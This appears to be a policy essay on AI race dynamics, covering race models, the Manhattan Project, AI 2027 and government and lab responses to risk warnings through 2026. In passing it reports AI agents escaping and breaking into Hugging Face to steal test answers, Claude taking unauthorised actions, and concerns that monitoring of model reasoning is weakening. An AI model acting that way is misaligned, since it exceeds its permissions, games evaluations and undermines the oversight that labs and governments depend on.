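To see why, suppose two rival teams each regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, because at any higher level the team behind would overtake it by taking more risk. A lead of 0.1 then means a 90% risk of disaster. The average lead is a third, so the average risk is 67%.

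In a quarter of these races, however, the lead is more than 0.5, and knowing this makes the leader more careful than it would have been in ignorance. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found the same two opposing effects in a model of states racing to use a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they discover that they are close. An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used this finding to challenge the conclusion that races are more dangerous when knowledge is public.

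Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. The earlier model is an extreme case in which even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

Being behind in a race can affect how much risk a competitor takes. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a leader and a laggard who must decide whether to deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, in contrast to the case of highly hostile rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind led human participants to develop unsafely.

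In these models, the most dangerous information is that a hostile rival is close or slightly ahead, and that a small lead will decide the outcome. Race forecasts often include both claims. The models assume that the information is accurate, but a wrong forecast can have the same effect.

### The fear of a German bomb

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, largely drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard. It said that a nuclear chain reaction would almost certainly be possible soon, and that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, though much less certain. It ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that physicists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. The letter gave no probability and never mentioned a race, but its readers could easily infer that there was a race.

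Einstein's letter had a fairly small effect. Roosevelt received it in October 1939 and set up a committee, which began with a grant of $6,000 and made slow progress for two years. He approved a much larger effort in October 1941, after a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. The British work had grown out of a March 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from the Nazis who had independently worked out that a bomb might be practical and also feared that Germany would build one. The Americans would probably have started in earnest at about the same time without Einstein's letter, but they might have started much later if nobody had feared a German bomb.

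The fear was reasonable but turned out to be mistaken. Germany had started a uranium programme in April 1939, but by 1942 its army had decided that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war. German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The race forecast led one side to race against a rival that had largely dropped out. It was not self-fulfilling in the simplest sense, because it did not make Germany race.

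The United States kept working on the bomb after an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg in late 1944 showing how little the Germans had achieved. In the two-player game, this news should have raised q and made restraint more attractive. But by then the United States had spent heavily on the bomb, was still at war with Japan and was beginning to think about the Soviet Union. Joseph Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist to leave Los Alamos because Germany was no longer a threat. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

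The project also helped to start a race with the Soviet Union. Szilard had persuaded physicists in the United States and Britain to stop publishing their work on fission so that Germany could not use it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had disappeared from Western journals, guessed from their absence that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb. Soviet spies were already supplying better evidence, and the Soviet Union would surely have built a bomb after Hiroshima anyway.

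### "Situational Awareness" and a second Manhattan Project

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that superintelligence could follow soon after. He expected the US government to take charge with its own project by 2027 or 2028, and he thought it vital that the United States and its allies stay well ahead of China.

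Safety was one of his reasons. He argued that with a comfortable lead, the United States could slow down at the most dangerous point, but with a lead of only a few months it would have to rush. This agrees with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. But that model takes each team's capability as given, so it leaves out the possibility that a government will work harder to catch up when it sees its rival trying to pull ahead. Both countries would then have more advanced AI, but the gap between them would be no larger.

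In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed first among its main recommendations for the year a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission proposed long-term contracts with leading AI and data-centre companies and the highest priority for AI in defence supply, but did not mention safety in the recommendation.

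The evidence that Aschenbrenner's essays led to this recommendation is circumstantial. The recommendation came five months after the essays, and both use the Manhattan Project as a model and treat AGI as something a country can win. The essays were widely read in Washington and Silicon Valley that summer, so some of the people who worked on the recommendation had very likely heard of them. But no public document seems to show that the commissioners took the idea from him.

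Each part of the recommendation also has other plausible sources. Congress created the commission in 2000 to examine the security implications of trade with China, so it would have considered Chinese competition without the essays. AI companies were already telling the US government that America had to lead in AI, and Altman had already suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in 2015. A draft of the recommendation from before June 2024 would show that the essays were not necessary, while a commissioner's statement that they had changed his or her mind would be good evidence that they mattered. Without either, the most one can say is that the essays may have made AGI, rather than AI in general, seem a natural subject for such a recommendation.

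### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that tries to win "twin arms races" against its American competitors and China. In mid-2026, the Chinese leadership commits fully to AI, although China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. In one of the story's two endings, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the Americans slow down in time to regain control.

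*AI 2027* warns against racing, but it also gives readers reasons to race. It puts the leading Chinese company about six months behind OpenBrain. When a critic doubted that one American company would dominate, the AI Futures Project replied that progress would be so fast that even a small lead in time would become a large gap in capability. In this forecast, then, the rivals are close and the race is decisive. Racers in the published models are least careful when both conditions hold. Believing the forecast could therefore be dangerous, though this is not evidence that it is wrong.

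AI 2027 states that its goal is predictive accuracy. A footnote acknowledges that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. "We emphatically are not doing this," the writers add, saying they hope the events they describe will not happen. But a forecast can be self-fulfilling even if its writers don't want it to be.

Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, made an objection of this kind soon after publication. She wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes "accurately" was highly counterproductive for making them good. In her view, the authors' credentials and the smooth, detailed narrative made the events seem inevitable, and the scenario should instead have drawn attention to the points at which people could change them. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she added that a friend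 who works on AI safety had found the scenario discouraging. Her interviewer drew a comparison with war games, in which people who assume from the start that a country wants to escalate read everything it does as escalation, and cause more of it by responding accordingly.

Huang says Kokotajlo gave her three answers. First, he did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy either, but he doubted the scenario would have that much influence. Second, he and his colleagues would publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, which would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. Third, he said there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to use their influence behind the scenes. Huang thought Kokotajlo probably underrated his own influence, and asked why he and his colleagues had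 not waited to publish the forecast and the recommendations together.

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 scenario's website in its first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project. The group has also run a four-hour exercise based on the scenario more than thirty times, with participants including congressional staff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group says the exercise begins in April 2027, after China has stolen the leading American AI, so players can try to end the race but cannot prevent it from starting.

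In May 2025, after the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read *AI 2027*, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans could then be "enslaved" to Chinese AI. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* also says he appeared to refer to the scenario while discussing the arms race with China.

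Vance's answer fits the game with a shared danger, because Douthat asked about a danger to everyone and Vance replied that he doubted China would hold back. Critics of the scenario say this proves it failed, because a warning about losing control of AI had reached the vice-president and he was still talking about beating China. Its defenders reply that American officials had thought about China this way for years, and that it is already an achievement that a vice-president didn't dismiss a pause.

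The defenders seem to have the better argument. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, so he already wanted to win. When Douthat interviewed him later, he treated a pause as an open question, although Douthat's question may have prompted that as much as the scenario did. One interview is also weak evidence about how a government will act. But if *AI 2027* affected the race through Vance, it probably did not do so by making him want to race.

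Kokotajlo thinks the race was already under way inside the companies. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that part of his motivation was to "wake up the world" to what many AI researchers expected. He described the companies' plan as building superintelligence before China and then beating China, and said they say little about the second part in public. If this is accurate, *AI 2027* mostly told outsiders what insiders already believed. That would limit its effect on the companies but not on governments, which had more to learn from it.

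### A plan to delay superintelligence

The recommendations that Kokotajlo had promised Huang came in July 2026, fifteen months after the forecast, as *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by a decade. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, but Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that everything apart from the main recommendations is a prediction of what would happen if governments adopted them.

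Much of the plan is meant to make it safe for a government to hold back even if it does not trust its rival. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who also contributed to the new scenario, explains how this would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move almost all of them to data centres that each side can inspect. The group estimates that this would cover 98.5% of existing chips. Even if China hid the other 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, the group calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

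Inspection raises q, because each side can see that the other is holding back. The plan also changes the payoffs. New data centres would have kill switches or be built in third countries, so that each side could destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. A side would then gain less by cheating and lose less by trusting a cheat. Suppose that racing alone is worth 1.5 instead of 2, and holding back alone is worth 0.5 instead of 0. The threshold for q falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so a government would do better to hold back even if it thought its rival was 70% likely to race.

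Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. He thinks China would take the offer more seriously from a government that had already made sacrifices itself, though China might catch up slightly in the meantime. This approach would work well with the payoffs in the first table, since a rival that sees the other side hold back does best by holding back too. It would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival would respond by racing.

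The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. In Axios' *First look*, he says it is still good to recommend the right course, even to an audience that probably won't listen. The group is now openly doing something close to what it disowned in the footnote to *AI 2027*, by publishing a story in the hope that people will make it come true. This time, readers know about that hope, and the authors want the outcome they describe.

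The new scenario also addresses Huang's main complaint, because it describes what governments could do, but it still depends on the old forecast. One reader commented on the announcement that the plan assumes political leaders will come to see AI as a race to superintelligence that they cannot separate from relations with China, but that most politicians see AI and China as unrelated subjects. If the reader is right, leaders would have to believe in the race before they saw any need for a treaty to end it, and some might respond by trying to win.

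### The case against talking about a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of describing AI development as a race from the dangers of an actual race. The description can do harm even if nobody is racing, because people who think they are in a race have less patience for careful discussion and less interest in cooperation. It can also start a real race, in which the racers may neglect safety or come into conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that researchers instead describe AI as a shared effort with benefits for everyone.

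In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the argument to the United States and China. He found little evidence that China's leaders were racing to build superintelligence. They wanted China to lead in AI, but they seemed more interested in using it throughout the economy. American companies and officials had nonetheless used the supposed race to argue against regulation. He feared that acting as if the race were real would push China into it.

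A rival's preparation is easy to mistake for racing because the two look much alike. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. If a government builds huge data centres in case its rival races, the rival sees the same evidence it would see if that government were racing.

The usual reply is that the rivalry is real and would continue even if forecasters stayed silent. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, well before *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* were published. Governments also have intelligence services and can see data centres and chip orders for themselves. If careful forecasters stopped writing about a race, officials would hear about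 it only from companies that want subsidies and people who want to win the race.

This reply is convincing about rivalry but less so about a race to superintelligence. Two countries can compete for years over chips, exports and military uses of AI without either one trying to build superintelligence before it knows how to control it. The decisions of 2017 and 2022 are strong evidence of competition in general, but they don't show that China was racing for superintelligence in 2024 or 2025. A forecast that doesn't separate the two presents evidence of competition as if it were evidence of such a race. By late 2026 the leaders of both countries were talking about joint guardrails for AI while still competing over it.

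Writers can also discuss the rivalry without predicting that the other side will race, by saying that "the rival will race if it expects us to." In the two-player game, this is true whether or not a race happens. The forecast "the rival will race" is true only if each side expects the other to race, and an official who reads it doesn't learn how his own government's plans affect whether the rival races.

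## What governments and developers did after risk warnings

JD Vance's answer about a pause was only a statement, which is the easiest response a government can make to a warning. A government can also set up an institution, make binding rules or slow AI development. The table sorts the main responses into two periods, one beginning with the open letters of 2023 and the other in mid-2026.

| Response | 2023–2025 | June–December 2026 |
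|---|---|---|
| Words | Governments acknowledge that AI could cause catastrophe | The US and Chinese leaders discuss shared guardrails |
| Institutions | Government AI safety institutes; company safety frameworks | Outside evaluators inside a lab; a US–China channel for AI incidents |
| Binding rules | EU and California laws; a US reporting requirement, revoked in 2025 | Temporary federal restrictions on particular models |
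| Actual slowing | None that anyone has documented | Two companies pause some work, then resume |

All of these responses came after warnings, but by 2026 warnings were so frequent that almost any action would have followed one. Between 4 June and 12 September, AI companies and well-known researchers issued at least eight prominent warnings. Of the 101 days in that period, 29 were either the day of one of these warnings or in the week after. An action unrelated to any warning therefore had a 29% chance of looking like a response to one. Officials' stated reasons and whether they had already planned to act are more useful than timing for telling whether a warning caused an action, hastened it or merely came first.

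### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs in an open letter to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

No lab announced a pause and no government imposed one. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Altman did say in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail, and he gave no sign that it had changed OpenAI's plans.

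Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the failed pause "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thinks studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling more capable ones. Amodei ran one of the companies that would have had to stop, so he is not a neutral judge. But the letter did have a related weakness, because it called for an immediate pause that, as *Coordinated Pausing* points out, was not linked to tests for dangerous capabilities. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

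The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a much shorter warning on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. Hypertext noted at the time that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not say they would stop developing their models. The statement contained no request to stop, which made it easy to sign and left no way to tell later whether a signatory had kept to it.

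### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

The best evidence that a warning influenced a head of government is a speech that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, gave on 26 October 2023. He quoted the extinction statement and announced an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models so that companies were not the only ones checking their own work. He also said that his government would not rush to regulate.

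The institute grew out of a taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with stakes in more than 50 AI companies. On 13 April 2023 Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He expected the race to continue and thought it would probably take a major misuse of AI to make governments take the risks seriously. Nine weeks later the British government appointed him to chair the taskforce. Britain had acted without such a misuse, and his essay may have contributed to that.

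Hogarth's essay cannot have caused the government to create the taskforce, which was announced in March, even before the pause letter, as part of a review of foreign and defence policy. In April the government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million, largely to build Britain's own AI capability and to help people adopt safe AI. The warnings more plausibly changed what the taskforce did. Under Hogarth it recruited researchers to test models for dangerous capabilities, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth also co-wrote a well-known annual report on AI, so ministers might have given him a job without the essay, though probably not one so focused on extreme risks.

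Warnings also draw people to work in such institutions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 410* that many people go into AI policy because they literally believe that badly managed AI could end the world. He knows many of these people.

Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement and two weeks after meeting Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street. He had other reasons to hold one, since he wanted Britain to have a leading role in technology after Brexit and ChatGPT had put AI on governments' agendas. The warnings probably explain why the summit was about safety. Without them, he might still have held a summit, but perhaps on investment or skills.

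The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on understanding the risks but accepted no limits on development. Leading companies also agreed to let governments test their models before release, which left the companies in control of the release itself. Later hosts moved away from the theme of safety, calling the 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and the 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit.

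### Company safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards each would require. The company said it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before Bletchley, and at the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to adopt frameworks. The governments probably sped up the frameworks but did not invent them. Anthropic had drawn on work by the evaluation group now called METR, whose staff were worried about catastrophic risk well before 2023. No published percentage or letter seems to have been decisive. A framework also suited the companies better than a pause, because it let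 them continue development until their own tests showed a problem.

### Laws, and the American reversal

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which an AI turns against people. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried before, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed may have been half joking, but officials' fears about AI can come from many sources.

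The European Union would have had an AI law without the warnings, since the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nearly two years before the pause letter. ChatGPT later drew attention to how little the draft covered general-purpose models. In April 2023, the members of the European Parliament negotiating the law replied publicly to the pause letter, saying that they shared some of its concerns but not its more alarmist claims. The warnings may have strengthened the rules for the most capable models.

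California's law has the clearest connection to the people who issued the warnings. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, and its political arm co-sponsored a 2024 bill that would have required developers to test large models and keep the ability to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report influenced SB 53, a weaker bill by the state senator who wrote the first one. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

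SB 53 probably would not exist in this form without people who feared catastrophe, but it came 28 months after the extinction statement and is based mainly on transparency. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a similar point, counting from the launch of ChatGPT. It questions why legislators would pass strict rules in less than a year when light ones took almost three.

At the federal level, by contrast, Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office in January 2025, and in June his administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That October, hundreds of scientists, politicians and entrepreneurs signed a new statement from the Future of Life Institute, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). The statement itself called for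 a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. In December, Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws in court.

The warnings of 2023 may have contributed to this reversal if they encouraged Biden's order, because the order gave opponents something to campaign against. In July 2024 the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Biden's approach to AI as one of their reasons for supporting Trump. But they were just as unhappy about cryptocurrency rules and taxes, and Biden's AI order was one of 78 measures that Trump revoked on the same day. He would very likely have revoked it even if nobody had campaigned against it.

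### What changed in mid-2026

The Trump administration began restricting AI models in 2026, although it had dismissed most warnings about them. According to Axios, it acted because Anthropic disclosed on 7 April that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. By June, the White House had created a voluntary scheme that could give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models (Scribner, 2026, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*).

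In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that both were suspended for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after deciding that it had similar capabilities.

On 10 June, Amodei published an essay calling for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He welcomed policymakers' growing openness to action and worried that they were at least a year behind the technology. Within days, the government ordered Anthropic's models blocked. Officials were acting on what the models could do, so the timing is not evidence that Amodei had persuaded them.

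Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos was also a publication, and the company could have delayed it. But it reported an ability that others could check, whereas officials who rely on a risk estimate have to trust somebody's judgement about the future. An official who doubts that AI will ever threaten humanity can still see why a foreign government should not have a tool that breaks into widely used software.

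The companies also began asking for a way to slow down together. Quartz (2026) reports that on 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. It did not pause on its own, arguing that this would only change which lab led. A few days later, OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

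On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, where they stole the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, so the news might well have come out anyway. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure and had 1,134 signatories by the end of its first day, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. About a quarter signed anonymously.

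Nolan links the statement to the breach, which surely made some people readier to sign, but the idea probably did not come from it. *Pacing the Frontier* is about AI that automates AI research and does not mention escaped agents, and Anthropic had made much the same argument in June. The staff who signed were not defying their employers. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories did not promise to slow down themselves, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

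### Two pauses

The only documented slowdowns in either period resulted from the companies' own incidents. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. Scribner reports that both companies resumed work once they had added safeguards.

These pauses were short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a generational leap, on 3 September, six weeks after disclosing the breach. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Nobody has published an estimate of how much extra time the two pauses provided, but it was clearly far less than that.

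Several outside experts thought the breach might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. Nolan found that OpenAI had not confirmed whether the breach crossed that threshold. The company did pause some work and later rewrote its safety rules. The framework may have made the pause more likely, but OpenAI had many other reasons to pause after its agents broke into another firm.

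The sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the agents' behaviour in the incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, which the New York State Assembly published on 3 September 2026. The Trump administration had seen the same incidents, but at about the same time it won unanimous support from the G20 countries for guidelines that recommend lighter regulation of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

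### The warnings of September

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and he said this was becoming less dependable. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which he wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce.

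Pachocki committed OpenAI to hold back further scaling "as needed", but gave no date or threshold. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI, because he believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had meanwhile tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

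Two days after the essay, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger backed Coxon with his own estimate of more than 10%. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, and Benton then announced that he had left too. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of it in the very near term and said he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

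Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with two similar resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Coxon was less senior than Leike and said little that was new, so the difference must be mostly due to the circumstances.

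Lichtenberg emphasises the backlash against data centres. In February and March 2026 most Americans opposed new ones, partly because of electricity bills, so by September a large audience was ready to hear the worst about AI companies. He also suggests that the post may have spread partly because it was already spreading. Both explanations fit the number of views, but they fit less well with what politicians proposed, which was largely about AI that escapes control. The incidents of that summer explain those proposals better. Claims about superhuman AI were also easier to believe that week than in 2024, because OpenAI had just released Astra and, on the day of Coxon's post, announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

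Within about two days of Coxon's warning, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced their bill to ban superintelligence the week before the warning, TheWrap reports, although people associate the two. The bill would also halt work on advanced models until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Coxon's post publicized the bill, and Sanders used the attention to invite other senators to a meeting about the danger.

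Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's position that same Tuesday. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Coxon posted late in the day, so Bessent was probably not answering him. Bessent's argument doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. He treats China's refusal to pause as certain, so evidence that China might pause would weaken his argument much more than raising the estimated risk of extinction from 10% to 20% would.

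### Amodei's plan and its first step

On 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because AI was increasingly building AI, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that such a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He did not give anyone else's warning as a reason. Coxon's resignation four days earlier may have affected when Amodei published, but he had probably already started writing the essay, since it included a three-step plan.

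The first step was for each frontier developer to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They might need government permission to do this under antitrust law. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify it.

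Altman quickly committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Altman's promise is one of the few cases of one publication plainly prompting another developer to make a commitment. Amodei may only have hastened it, since METR had published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and outside scrutiny of OpenAI was already growing. Amodei had also made the commitment easy to copy, because it demanded little of OpenAI compared with a delay, and refusing after Anthropic's promise would have looked bad.

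Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November, Anthropic had started working with its embedded evaluators and the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence recommending similar steps for the whole industry. The essay sets out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still considered an outright pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

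Critics doubt that a leading developer can slow a race by taking part in it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his appeal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but objects to Amodei's broader strategy of leading the industry and setting an example on safety. He argues that other companies copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions. The embedded evaluators are evidence that they copy at least some of the precautions. Amodei wrote in November that everything was now happening faster.

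### Washington and Beijing

Despite Bessent's answer, the United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on what they called "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

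Bessent described a more specific agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that it did not appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement would extend one that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. The two governments had been talking about AI well before the warnings of 2026, and leaders plan state visits months in advance. The summer's incidents probably help explain why the governments wanted an incident channel, and the warnings may have helped bring the word "superintelligence" into the talks.

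Neither government promised to slow AI development. An incident channel could still help one side explain that an attack came from an escaped agent and not from its armed forces, but it would not reveal whether the other side was secretly training a more dangerous model.

Also in November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Chinese scholars had also been following the American companies' proposals. A Fudan University paper concluded that Anthropic's idea of a coordinated pause would be viable only if both the United States and China took part.

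The Qiushi essay is directly relevant to Bessent's argument. If China's leaders believe that superintelligence could kill them too, they have a reason to hold back, and an American official should think it more likely that they would. But a government hoping to make its rival slow down would publish the same essay. China's statements would be better evidence if it also let inspectors into its data centres or gave up something it could not quickly regain.

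### A limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In 2015, Altman thought AI almost certainly could not be stopped.

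They suggested perplexity, a measure favoured by Pachocki that shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum that developers could not go below without approval. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because rival developers can compare it and because it tends to fall steadily as they train models with more computing power.

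Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. A developer could then build a more dangerous agent while staying within the limit.

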